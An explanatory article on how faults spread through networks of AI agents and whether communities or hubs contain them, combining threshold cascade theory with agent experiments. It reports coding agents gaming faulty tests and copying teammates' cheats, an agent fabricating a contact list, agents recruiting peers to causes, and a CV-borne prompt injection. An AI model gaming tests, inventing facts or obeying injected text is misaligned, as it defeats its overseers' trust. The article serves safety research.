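# Do AI agent networks divided into communities contain spreading faults better than networks built around hubs?

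## Agents that read one another, and what it means to contain a fault

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it work towards a goal in a loop. It plans a step, acts on files, websites or other programs, observes the result and plans again. People increasingly run agents in groups whose members read one another's code, messages or conclusions. One agent's mistake can therefore turn up in a second agent's work and then in a third's, and an outsider who tricks one agent may reach others through it. How far a fault spreads depends both on the agents and on who reads whom, which designers can choose. They might split the agents into communities with few links between them, or have a few hub agents connect all the rest. Network scientists have long studied how such layouts affect the spread of diseases, rumours and blackouts, but experiments on AI agents are recent.

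In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a call between programs, a message in plain language, or a file that both can read and write. A slightly narrower definition is more useful for studying spread. A link runs from agent A to agent B when B reads what A has produced, and an agent network is a set of AI agents and these links between them. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws its networks the same way, with an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first agent's output enters the text that the second works from.

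The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents deliberately, with coding the main exception. But much larger groups do exist. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) mentions the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents whose joint projects led to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

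### A coding team as a network

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, set up teams of coding agents, for example. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the tests and told an agent that could not finish the task to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

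In the largest of the 17 experiments, networks of 256 agents worked for five rounds, and each agent saw the code that six particular teammates, its neighbours, had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

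A fault is any wrong or forbidden behaviour or belief that an agent shows, such as the cheat in the example. A seed is an agent that is faulty at the start, such as the planted cheater. A cascade is the chain of further faults that the seeds set off, and it is global when it reaches a large share of the network. An agent can read another agent's fault without adopting it. Xie and colleagues counted an agent as having adopted an error only if its output asserted the error or depended on it, which excluded agents that mentioned the claim to reject it.

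### Hubs, communities and clustering

In the following examples, there are twenty agents and, for simplicity, all reading is mutual. An agent's degree is the number of neighbours it has. In a star, one agent is linked to the other nineteen, which are linked only to it, so the centre has degree 19 and every other agent has degree 1. The centre is a hub, an agent with far more neighbours than most. In a ring, every agent has degree 2, so there is no hub.

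Larger hub-heavy networks are less extreme than a star. In one that Passaro and colleagues built from 10,000 simulated agents, about half had four or five neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100. Where reading goes only one way, an agent's degree splits into the number of agents that read it, which affects how widely it can spread a fault, and the number it reads, which affects how many chances it has to pick one up.

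In the community network, the twenty agents form four cliques of five, and every agent in a clique is linked to every other agent in it. Four more links, called bridges, join the cliques in a ring, and no agent is on more than one bridge. Each clique has ten links inside it and two leading out, so it is a community, meaning a group of agents with many links inside it and few to the rest. Any fault that passes from one community to another has to cross a bridge.

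*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) defines an agent's clustering as the share of possible links among its neighbours that actually exist. Average clustering is 0.84 in the four cliques and zero in the star and the simple ring.

A network can have high clustering without having communities, as a ring lattice shows. Suppose the twenty agents are back in a circle, each linked to the two nearest on either side. Every agent has degree 4, and three of the six possible links among its neighbours exist, so clustering is 0.5, a high value. But any five agents in a row have seven links among themselves and six leading out, wherever the row begins. A long stretch of a much bigger lattice would have few outward links for its size, but nothing marks where it should start or stop, and there are no bridges. Vaid's "clustered" networks were two-dimensional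 lattices of this sort, so they can show the effects of clustering but provide little evidence about compartments.

The usual baseline is a random graph, in which every pair of agents has the same probability of being linked. For twenty agents with an average of four neighbours each, that probability is about 0.21. Degrees stay fairly close to the average, and clustering is no higher than 0.21.

Very small teams cannot show all of these features. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) compares groups of five agents in layouts that include a star, a chain and a fully connected team. Five agents are enough to study a hub but too few to form meaningful communities.

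### Three kinds of fault

The same network may treat different faults differently, because they do not all pass from agent to agent in the same way.

An honest error is a mistake that nobody planted and that breaks no rule. Reid and colleagues describe one from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Errors like this spread because the next agent accepts them as input. In principle another source can contradict them, but here the humans' corrections were not enough.

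A copied bad practice is a forbidden method that an agent adopts because it appears to work or to be acceptable. The cheating in Vaid's experiments is an example. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every cheater wrote original code, so the agents picked up the method from their teammates, or perhaps the belief that it was allowed. Among agents that saw a cheat which the team's record marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar kind of transfer, which agents based on small open models could induce in agents based on stronger commercial models.

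An injected instruction is text that an outsider places in material an agent reads so that the agent will treat it as an order. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, National Cyber Security Centre, Britain, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. This works because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. The injected text can spread through a network when it also includes an instruction to pass it on to other agents.

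In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of self-spreading fault: text that a shared memory stores and serves word for word, strings that force a model to repeat them, and ideas that one agent persuades another to adopt. They studied the third kind by giving one of six coding agents a cause, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy, and the drive to recruit the others. A short warning in the other agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. A warning would probably do less against a memory that copies text automatically.

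So there is no reason to assume that all three spread by the same rule. An instruction that works may well work the first time an agent reads it, and a second copy may add little. An agent that reads an honest error may also read correct statements that contradict it, so it may be more likely to accept the error when several neighbours repeat it. A bad practice could follow either pattern.

Some faults arise throughout a network at once instead of spreading from agent to agent, so no arrangement of links can contain them. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, even when that choice is bad. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started a shared software project at the same moment, 18 of which gave a new branch of the code exactly the same name.

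### Four ways to measure containment

When a fault does spread, there are at least four reasonable ways to measure how well a network contains it, and they can disagree. In one hypothetical network of 100 agents, a fault always spreads to all ten agents in its group and no further. Another network of the same size has five hubs. A fault in a hub takes over the whole network, while a fault in any of the other 95 agents stays where it is. A cascade counts as global here if it reaches half of the agents.

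| Measure | Ten groups of ten | Five hubs and 95 others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random single fault becomes a global cascade | 0% | 5% |
| Mean number of agents lost to a random single fault | 10 | about 6 |
| Worst case over all starting points | 10 | 100 |
| Smallest number of seeds that tips the whole network | 10 | 1 |

The hub network does better on the mean but worse on every other measure. It suits someone who expects frequent random errors and can repair each damaged agent with the same modest effort, but not someone who is worried about an attacker who knows how the network is connected.

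The smallest number of seeds needed to tip a network depends on where they are placed. Passaro and colleagues simulated populations that had settled on one of two words, using behaviour extracted from four language models. They then added a committed minority, agents that always push the other word and never change, and looked for the smallest share that made the population switch in half of the runs. With the committed agents in random positions, the median share was 16.0% in the hub-heavy network and 12.8% in a more even one, so the hub-heavy network was harder to tip. It became the easier one to tip when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, where 2.6% was enough, against 6.4% in the other network. The hub-heavy network also had nearly twice as many links per agent, so its hubs may not explain the whole difference. The reversal is still a good reason to check where the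 seeds were before accepting any claim that a layout is robust.

### Compartments contain, hubs spread?

The common intuition is that compartments contain trouble and hubs spread it. A hub has many readers, and a bridge is a narrow passage.

Some results with agents fit this. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the first infected agent message only one other agent, so that its messages could reach the rest only through that agent, far fewer agents adopted the cause than in a fully connected team. The researchers had evolved the messages in the fully connected team, which probably exaggerates the gap. Xie and colleagues found that errors saturated a team with a central agent quickly and built up more slowly in a decentralised one, although the final reach was nearly the same, at 100% and 98% respectively.

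Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for early growth. Let β be the chance that one faulty neighbour passes on an error in a round, and δ the chance that a faulty agent drops it. A small fault grows at first if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius, is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. For the ring of twenty agents ρ is 2. For the star it is about 4.4, with one link fewer than the ring, and that is the intuition about hubs in numerical form. But for the four cliques ρ is about 4.4 as well. They have more than twice as many links as the star, and those links sit where a fault can circulate among the same few agents. By this test the compartments give no early protection. Any protection has to come later, at the bridges, and the condition covers only the first steps of a cascade.

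Narrow passages also have a drawback, because corrections and missing facts must pass through them too. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports experiments that disturbed the messages within small teams. Chains and hierarchies failed in about 95% of the disturbed runs, while a flat team with an additional path for the evidence failed in 32%. Removing links can therefore make a team more fragile. The experiments tested communication faults, such as a message that never arrived, rather than errors that spread when agents adopt them, so the figures do not show that open networks resist contagion.

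A more serious doubt concerns the assumption that each faulty neighbour acts independently. If an agent becomes faulty only once enough of its neighbours are faulty, a hub with many sound neighbours may be hard to corrupt, while a close-knit group may help a fault spread by exposing each agent to it through several neighbours. A bridge between groups exposes the agent at its far end to only one faulty neighbour, so the fault crosses only if one is enough.

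## The threshold rule and when a small fault becomes a large cascade

The standard model of spread that needs reinforcement comes from the sociologist Duncan Watts. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gives every agent a threshold φ between 0 and 1. An agent with k neighbours switches once at least a fraction φ of them have switched, and it never switches back. If m of its neighbours are faulty, it therefore becomes faulty when

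m / k ≥ φ

With φ = 0.18, an agent with four neighbours becomes faulty when just one of them is, since 1/4 is more than 0.18. An agent with ten neighbours needs two faulty ones, and one with a hundred needs eighteen. Watts had fads, new technologies and power failures in mind, but the rule applies to anything an agent either has or has not adopted.

### Shares, counts and independent contacts

In single-contact spread, each faulty neighbour passes on the fault with probability p, independently of the others. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give the probability that at least one of K faulty neighbours does so as 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.3, that is 30% for one faulty neighbour, 51% for two and 66% for three. Sound neighbours don't change this probability, but under Watts's rule they matter because they increase k, the agent's total number of neighbours, and so lower the fraction that is faulty.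 Under that rule, an agent with ten neighbours and a threshold of 0.18 never fails with one faulty neighbour and always fails with two.

A third possibility is that an agent fails once a set number of its neighbours are faulty, whatever their share. Physicists call this rule bootstrap percolation, and *Bootstrap Percolation on Complex Networks* (2010) contrasts it with Watts's rule. If the number is two, an agent with four neighbours fails when half of them are faulty, while an agent with a hundred fails when 2% are. Hubs are then the easiest agents to tip, whereas a share threshold makes them the hardest. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) describes a result for networks with a few very large hubs. Under a count threshold, the number of seeds needed for a giant cascade grows more slowly than the network, so in a big enough network a tiny share of the agents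 can start one.

There are arguments for both rules. Watts used shares because he reasoned that each signal matters less to an agent that receives more of them. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) derives the share rule from a game in which neighbours gain by matching. Suppose agents exchange files, and two neighbours each gain q if both use a new format, 1 − q if both use the old one, and nothing if their formats differ. If m of an agent's k neighbours use the new format, the agent gains mq by switching and (k − m)(1 − q) by staying, so it should switch once m/k reaches 1 − q. For example, if q is 0.6, an agent should switch once 40% of its neighbours use the new format.

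A count rule seems more natural when the other neighbours are silent. If two reports out of ten give a false figure and the other eight never mention it, an agent may register only that two sources agree. If the other eight give the correct figure, the share of reports with the false one matters. The same agent could therefore follow different rules for different faults. The language-model agents measured in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) followed neither rule exactly.

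The effects of the first two exposures may be enough to tell threshold spread from single-contact spread. Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, built a model that includes both as special cases. Individuals meet at random, sometimes receive a dose from an infected one, and become infected when the doses they remember add up to their threshold. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that one and two exposures infect someone. If P₁ is at least half of P₂, the contagion behaves like an ordinary disease, even if exposures are not strictly independent. If P₁ is smaller than that, the outcome can depend on a critical mass. In one of their examples, the contagion died out when 17.4% of the population was infected at the start, but reached 90% of the population when 17.5% was. The model has no fixed network, so this test cannot show which network layout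 would stop the spread.

### Which agents a single faulty neighbour can tip

Suppose one agent in a large, sparse random graph becomes faulty. The graph has few short loops, so the seed's neighbours are very unlikely to be neighbours of one another. Each of them therefore sees exactly one faulty neighbour, a share of 1/k. It switches only if

1/k ≥ φ, which is the same as k ≤ 1/φ

Watts calls agents that meet this condition vulnerable and all others stable. With φ = 0.18, 1/φ is about 5.6, so agents with up to five neighbours are vulnerable.

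The agents that have just switched expose new agents to the fault, and each of these again has only one faulty neighbour. While the cascade is small, it can therefore spread only through vulnerable agents. If these form small islands surrounded by stable agents, the fault fills the one or few islands that touch the seed, then stops. For the cascade to become global, the vulnerable agents must form a connected cluster that takes up a fixed share of the network, whatever its size.

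Stable agents withstand a small cascade, but once a large vulnerable cluster has switched, many stable agents have several faulty neighbours and begin to switch too. In Watts's simulations, a global cascade spread to nearly every node that had a path to the seed, even when the vulnerable cluster was a small part of the network. Watts offered the switching of stable nodes as a plausible explanation for this but did not prove that it must always happen.

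### The cascade condition

We can calculate whether such a cluster exists. Let pₖ be the share of agents with k neighbours, z the average number of neighbours, and ρₖ the probability that an agent with k neighbours is vulnerable (ρₖ is unrelated to the spectral radius ρ of the previous section). If all agents have the same threshold φ, ρₖ is 1 for k up to 1/φ and 0 above that.

Now follow a link from a faulty agent to one of its neighbours. Well-connected agents are at the end of more links, so the chance of arriving at an agent with k neighbours is k pₖ / z. That agent switches with probability ρₖ, and if it does, it has k − 1 other links along which to pass the fault on. On average, each link from a faulty agent leads to

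Σₖ (k pₖ / z) × ρₖ × (k − 1)

new links from faulty agents. The fault grows if this average is above 1, which is how *Service adoption spreading in online social networks* (2017) writes the condition. Multiplying by z gives the form in which Watts published it:

Σₖ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

In a random graph with φ = 0.18, the sum stops at k = 5. Agents with one neighbour add nothing to it, because they have no other neighbour to infect.

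| Neighbours of the agent | k(k − 1) | Contribution at mean degree 4 | Contribution at mean degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Left side of the condition | | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Value it must exceed | | 4 | 8 |

At mean degree 4, the left side is well above 4, so a single fault can become a global cascade. At mean degree 8, it is far below 8, and a single fault stays small in a very large network. The difference comes from the share of vulnerable agents, those with five neighbours or fewer, which is about 79% at mean degree 4 and only 19% at mean degree 8.

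Doubling the number of links therefore stops this cascade, but it would make a fault that spreads through single contacts more likely to cascade. If one faulty neighbour infects an agent with probability p, regardless of the agent's degree, then p replaces ρₖ and the cascade condition for a random graph becomes pz > 1. With p = 0.3, pz is 1.2 at mean degree 4 and 2.4 at mean degree 8. Letting every agent read output from more colleagues therefore protects the group against faults that spread only when a large enough share of an agent's neighbours are faulty, but leaves it more exposed to an injected instruction that works on first reading.

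### The window and its upper edge

For φ = 0.18, the condition holds between mean degrees of about 1.02 and 5.76, a range Watts calls the cascade window. Below this range, the network consists of small disconnected pieces, so a fault cannot spread far. Above it, too few agents are vulnerable for a large cascade. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give the upper edge as 1/φ, or 5.6 here, which is close to 5.76.

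Near the lower edge of the range, most agents are vulnerable and only the shortage of links limits the spread, so cascades come in all sizes, with small ones the most common. Near the upper edge, nearly every fault stops at once because it lands among stable agents. But a connected cluster of vulnerable agents still exists, and occasionally a fault hits it. The network is dense there, so the stable agents have many links to the cluster and fail after it does. Large cascades become rarer but bigger towards the upper edge, until they suddenly stop occurring.

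Watts simulated networks of 1,000 agents at a mean degree of 6.14, the upper edge for networks of that size. Only one of 1,000 random shocks caused a global cascade, and it spread to the whole network. Nothing about that shock would have identified it beforehand. Planting single faults at random is therefore an unreliable way to test an agent network for large cascades. If one fault in a thousand causes a large cascade, 300 such tests would have a 74% chance of finding none. A long record of small, harmless incidents would also be weak evidence of safety. It would help more to measure how agents respond to one faulty neighbour and then look for a connected group of agents that fail.

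### Uneven thresholds and larger seeds

The average threshold can be a poor guide to how far a cascade will spread. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) gives an example with ten agents that all see one another and have an average threshold of 4.5 adopters. If the thresholds run from 0 to 9, the first agent adopts unprompted, and each adoption triggers the next until all ten have adopted. If the second agent's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the cascade stops after the first agent, even though the average rises only to 4.6.

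Watts found that a wider spread of thresholds around the same average enlarges the cascade window. An agent with a low threshold can be vulnerable and still have many neighbours to pass a fault to. When the fault starts at a random agent, unequal numbers of neighbours shrink the window, since agents that are vulnerable only because they have few neighbours also have few to pass the fault to.

In the random graph with mean degree 8, a few weak agents can make global cascades possible again. Suppose that 9% of the agents, chosen at random, give way to any single faulty neighbour and the rest keep a threshold of 0.18. The left side of the condition would be 64 if every agent were weak and 2.7 if none were. With 9% weak, it is 0.09 × 64 + 0.91 × 2.7, or about 8.2, just above the limit of 8. A company could cause this by mixing a cheap model that readily accepts faulty input into a group of more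 resistant ones, without much change in the group's average resistance.

The condition also covers only cascades that start from very few seeds. In *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule*, Whitney (2009) simulated 4,500 agents with an average of 11.5 neighbours each. Only agents with up to four neighbours were vulnerable, so the network was far outside the window. Yet about 215 random seeds, just under 5% of the network, set off a cascade through almost all of it in perhaps a fifth of the runs. Cascades went from never happening to always happening within a range of about 10% in the number of seeds.

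In several of these cascades, the number of newly switched agents fell for many steps, stayed close to zero and then rose steeply. An operator who sees fewer new faults each hour may therefore conclude too early that the incident is over.

Whitney also found cascades from single seeds somewhat beyond the predicted boundary. A seed tips a small vulnerable cluster, two members of that cluster together tip a stable agent linked to both, and that agent happens to be linked to another vulnerable cluster. The theory for infinite networks leaves out such hops, but they can occur in real agent networks, which are finite.

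An AI deployment may well have many seeds at once. Many agents may read the same poisoned document, or copies of one model may make the same mistake, as when Anthropic's agents produced identical branch names. A network that is outside the window for one fault may not withstand simultaneous faults in 5% of its agents.

### What AI agents may not share with the model

The threshold rule's most obvious simplification is that a faulty agent stays faulty. Operators can restart an agent, clear its memory or correct it, and the agent may later become faulty again. Beji, Arfaoui and BenMiled (2026) simulated this case in *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks*. They used 50,000 agents, 1% of them faulty at the start, with an average of 100 neighbours each. An agent became faulty if a large enough share of its neighbours transmitted the fault in the same time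 step, and it recovered after a fixed number of steps.

The threshold had the largest effect on whether the fault survived. Keeping agents faulty for six steps instead of two raised the highest threshold at which the fault could persist by only 15–25%. Over this range, making agents harder to convince would help more than repairing them faster. The result may not carry over fully to AI agents, because the simulated agents forgot every exposure at the end of the step, while an AI agent may keep last week's messages in memory and add today's to them. Repairing an agent also leaves its earlier output in place. In the AI Village, the empty contact list continued to mislead agents that came across it.

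A fixed threshold can still describe an agent whose answers vary, as a language model's can when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Baumann and Starnini show that an agent which makes a fresh, independent decision each time another neighbour becomes faulty behaves exactly as if it had drawn a threshold at random at the start and kept it. This equivalence fails if the agent remembers its earlier decisions, because one refusal may make the next more or less likely. Operators can also shift many thresholds at once by updating the model or adding a warning to its instructions.

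New faults can also appear after the start. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) criticizes Watts's model for omitting this in the case of people, who may adopt a product spontaneously at any time. Honest errors by AI agents arise in the same way. If nobody repairs them, they accumulate, and a network that can absorb any one of them may eventually contain enough to set off a large cascade.

Watts also assumed that influence runs both ways along a link, so the agents that are easiest to tip have few neighbours to pass the fault to. This gives the network some protection. Reading between AI agents often goes one way. An agent's vulnerability then depends on how many agents it reads, and how far it spreads the fault depends on how many read it. An agent that reads two others and has two hundred readers is both easy to tip and able to spread the fault widely.

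The assumption of few short loops matters most for communities, which are full of them. Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson (2010), in *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks*, worked out what happens when some of an agent's neighbours are linked to each other. Let every agent have z neighbours, and let F₁ and F₂ be the probabilities that it switches with one and with two faulty neighbours. Two neighbours of a seed that are not linked to each other have z − 1 onward links each. If they are linked, they have only z − 2 each, but when one of them switches, the other sees a second faulty neighbour. The triangle carries the fault further on average if

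F₂ − F₁ > 1/(z − 2)

For triangles to help a fault spread among agents with five neighbours, the second faulty neighbour must raise an agent's probability of switching by more than a third. When each faulty neighbour acts independently, the second never adds that much near the point where cascades first become possible, so triangles hold back faults that can spread through a single contact. Under Watts's rule, with thresholds spread moderately around their average, Hackett and colleagues found that triangles made cascades larger when agents had between 4 and 28 neighbours, and smaller otherwise.

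The threshold rule can be applied to the four cliques of five from the previous section, although the cascade condition cannot. Three agents in each clique have four neighbours, and the two at the ends of bridges have five. At a threshold of 0.18 all of them are vulnerable, and one fault spreads to all twenty agents. At 0.22 a fault still spreads through its own clique, but the agent across each bridge has only one faulty neighbour in five, a share of 0.20, and does not switch. The fault therefore stops at five agents, wherever it starts.

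## How AI agents respond to faulty neighbours

Whether a fault crosses a bridge between communities depends on what an agent does when exactly one of its neighbours is faulty. Researchers usually have to infer how people respond to their neighbours from records of who adopted what and when, but they can describe a situation to a language model and ask it for a decision hundreds of times, changing only the number of faulty neighbours. The agent's response curve is the probability that it adopts the fault, plotted against that number.

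An agent's chance of becoming faulty rises with its number of faulty neighbours differently under single-contact spread and threshold spread. Under single-contact spread, if each faulty neighbour acts independently, the first raises the chance most and each later one raises it less. Under threshold spread, the chance stays low for the first few faulty neighbours and then climbs steeply.

### Claims that an agent cannot check

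Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured such curves for claims about the next day's temperature in Boston, which a model cannot verify from what it has learned. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim, added that the others had not weighed in, and asked for one word, ADOPT or DECLINE. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score before it answers. If a is the score for ADOPT and d the score for DECLINE, the probability of adoption is

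1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Equal scores give a 50% probability of ADOPT, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 88%. Because the scores give the probability directly, there is no need to ask the same question many times.

The probability that an agent accepted a claim rose along an S-shaped curve as more peers endorsed it. Banerjee and Moghaddas define the threshold as the number of endorsing peers at which this probability reaches 50%, interpolating between whole numbers. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the threshold was 2.1 peers when the claimed temperature was plausible, 5.2 when it was borderline and 9.9 when it was implausible. The source of the endorsements mattered as much as the claim itself. Qwen2.5 3B, an even smaller model, needed three endorsements from experts to accept a plausible claim, but 9.4 from unreliable peers.

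The agent's own instructions had a still larger effect, though they were only a few lines long. Qwen agents with a credulous persona accepted even implausible claims from a single peer, while those with a hardened persona never accepted any claim, even when all ten peers did.

The effects of plausibility, source and persona on the threshold were close to additive. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested three levels of each factor, in all 27 combinations. A formula that added a fixed effect for each level explained 92% of the variation in the threshold for Qwen and 80% for Mistral. If larger models behave the same way, an operator could estimate the threshold for an untested combination from a few measured ones.

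The S-shape may be partly due to the prompt's wording, though. Banerjee and Moghaddas instructed their standard persona to accept what "enough trusted peers" accepted unless it was clearly false, which is close to telling it to follow a threshold. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found S-shaped curves without that instruction, although they did ask the model to take its peers' answers into account. They assigned the model an initial yes or no answer to a question about green energy, mandatory vaccination or responsible AI, told it what share of its ten peers had answered the opposite, and asked again.

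Gemini 1.5 Flash generally changed its answer once about 70% of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o-mini, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested on some of the green-energy questions, did so when only 40–50% disagreed. Both models are old, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them, which shows that a threshold measured on one model doesn't reliably predict another's.

The direction of the change also mattered. On questions about attitudes, such as whether the agent felt positively about green energy, Gemini switched from yes to no when 63% of its peers said no, but from no to yes only when 93% said yes. On questions about values, switching from yes to no took 85% of peers, while switching from no to yes took 63%. Correcting an agent may therefore take many more neighbours than misleading it did, or fewer, depending on the question.

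The remaining peers sided with the agent in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment but were silent in Banerjee and Moghaddas's. Both experiments used ten peers, so neither can show whether agents respond to the share of faulty neighbours or to their number. The agents also saw no arguments in either experiment. Ko, Shin and colleagues found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that arguments have an effect of their own. An agent making the final decision for a group became less accurate as the number of adversaries grew, and also when its peers were more capable or argued at greater length.

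### Neither a fixed share nor a fixed number

Baumann and Starnini varied the number of neighbours. They told agents built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to act as social media users who wanted engagement. Each agent saw a political post, read that m of the k peers it followed supported the post, and decided whether to share it. They measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shared the post. They repeated the question 200 times for every combination of m and k, using 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries for each of four posts.

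Under Watts's rule, an agent that sees 2 of its 10 contacts share a post should respond like one that sees 20 of 100 share it. But agents shared at most 1% of the time in the first case and between 20% and 94% of the time in the second, depending on the post.

A pure count rule also fails. The table gives the share of contacts at which an agent became more likely than not to pass on a post, with the range across the four posts, and converts that share into a number of contacts. This number would stay at six or seven under a count rule, but would grow as shown in the last column under a share rule.

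| Contacts of the agent | Threshold share | Threshold as a number | Number if the share had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 | 14–17 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 | 43–52 |

The number of faulty neighbours needed to tip an agent roughly doubles or triples while its number of contacts grows more than sevenfold. A rule based on a fixed count of faulty neighbours would therefore overstate how easily a hub is tipped, and a rule based on a fixed share would greatly understate it.

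Among agents with few contacts, whether an agent shared a post depended mostly on the post's content. When one of its three contacts had shared the post, an agent shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time, and the other three posts between 2% and 23% of the time. When one of its two contacts had shared the post, an agent shared "Migration must be limited" 41% of the time, but "Migration must be stopped", which differs by one word, only 4% of the time. At twenty contacts, the thresholds for the different posts were much more alike, between 28% and 34%.

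We can use these measurements directly in the cascade condition by replacing ρₖ, the probability that an agent with k neighbours is vulnerable, with f(1, k). On a random graph with a mean degree of 2, each link from an agent that has shared the gun post leads on average to 0.79 new links from agents that share it. For the other posts, the figure is between 0.03 and 0.33. All four figures are below 1, so a single share should not set off a global cascade in a large network of this kind. But the gun post's figure is close to 1, and in the full simulations a small group of seeds spread it widely.

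A low response curve can also be misleading when an agent gets several chances. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations an agent that had declined decided again whenever another of its contacts shared the post. The probability that it had shared by the time m contacts had done so was

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

If f were 10% at each of the first five steps, the cumulative probability would be 41%. An agent that rereads a growing discussion faces this risk repeatedly, so a test that queries it only once would understate the overall risk.

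The curves come from one small model and one prompt. Baumann and Starnini did not test whether the gun post would still stand out if they reworded it. Passing on a post to gain engagement is also a smaller step than relying on a colleague's false result. The general finding that a response depends on both m and k is the most likely to carry over, because nothing in a language model makes its response depend only on their ratio.

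### One accepted cheat is often enough

Vaid's coding agents come closer to real work, and several ran on recent models. In most of the experiments, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Because of the faulty test, this check accepted cheats and rejected honest work. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record from zero to three, with 78 agents at each step.

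The last column of the table, calculated from Vaid's figures, shows how many agents would cheat after three accepted cheats if each cheat independently had the same effect as the first.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | about 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | about 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

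In all three models, the first cheating neighbour had most of the effect, whereas in an S-shaped curve the first would have little. For Terra, later ones added even less than they would have if each had an independent chance of influencing the model. This may be because Terra copies readily on some programming problems and hardly ever on others, so where one cheating neighbour has no effect, a second or third usually has none either.

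Team agents on Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in view, while lone agents on the same model cheated only 7% of the time in Vaid's first experiment. The difference probably comes from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave only that sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence. An ill-judged instruction can therefore start a fault in many agents at once, before any of them has read another's work.

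In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. This result is still compatible with a true copying rate of up to about 3.5%, at which an agent with 30 readers would pass the cheat to about one of them on average. The result also can't be generalised to all models from the same company. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

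### Why rejecting a cheat does not stop it

Marking a cheat as rejected only partly deters other agents from copying it. When Vaid showed Luna agents the same cheat with different labels, most of them copied it even when the label was "rejected". When the cheat was marked as accepted, adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

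A more careful check did somewhat better. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always alongside its rejection, 59 (34%) cheated, still far above the rate among lone agents.

One of two explanations Vaid considers for the copying is that the label works as permission, because it shows what the team tolerates. The agents' written reasoning often cited the acceptance, and the effect of changing only the label also supports this explanation. Vaid then trained a detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to recognise statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and an explicit permission scores 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this evidence is weaker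 than the behavioural evidence.

The second explanation is that agents learn how to cheat from the record, because it contains working code that passes the faulty test. After a cheat is rejected, agents no longer have permission to use it, but they can still see how it works. If this explanation is right, deleting a rejected cheat from the record should protect the team better than labelling it, although Vaid has not tested this.

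A note telling agents what was wrong with the test also reduced copying, but less in Luna than in the other two models. Copying fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, from 61% to 32% in Terra and from 95% to 81% in Luna.

### What sound neighbours contribute

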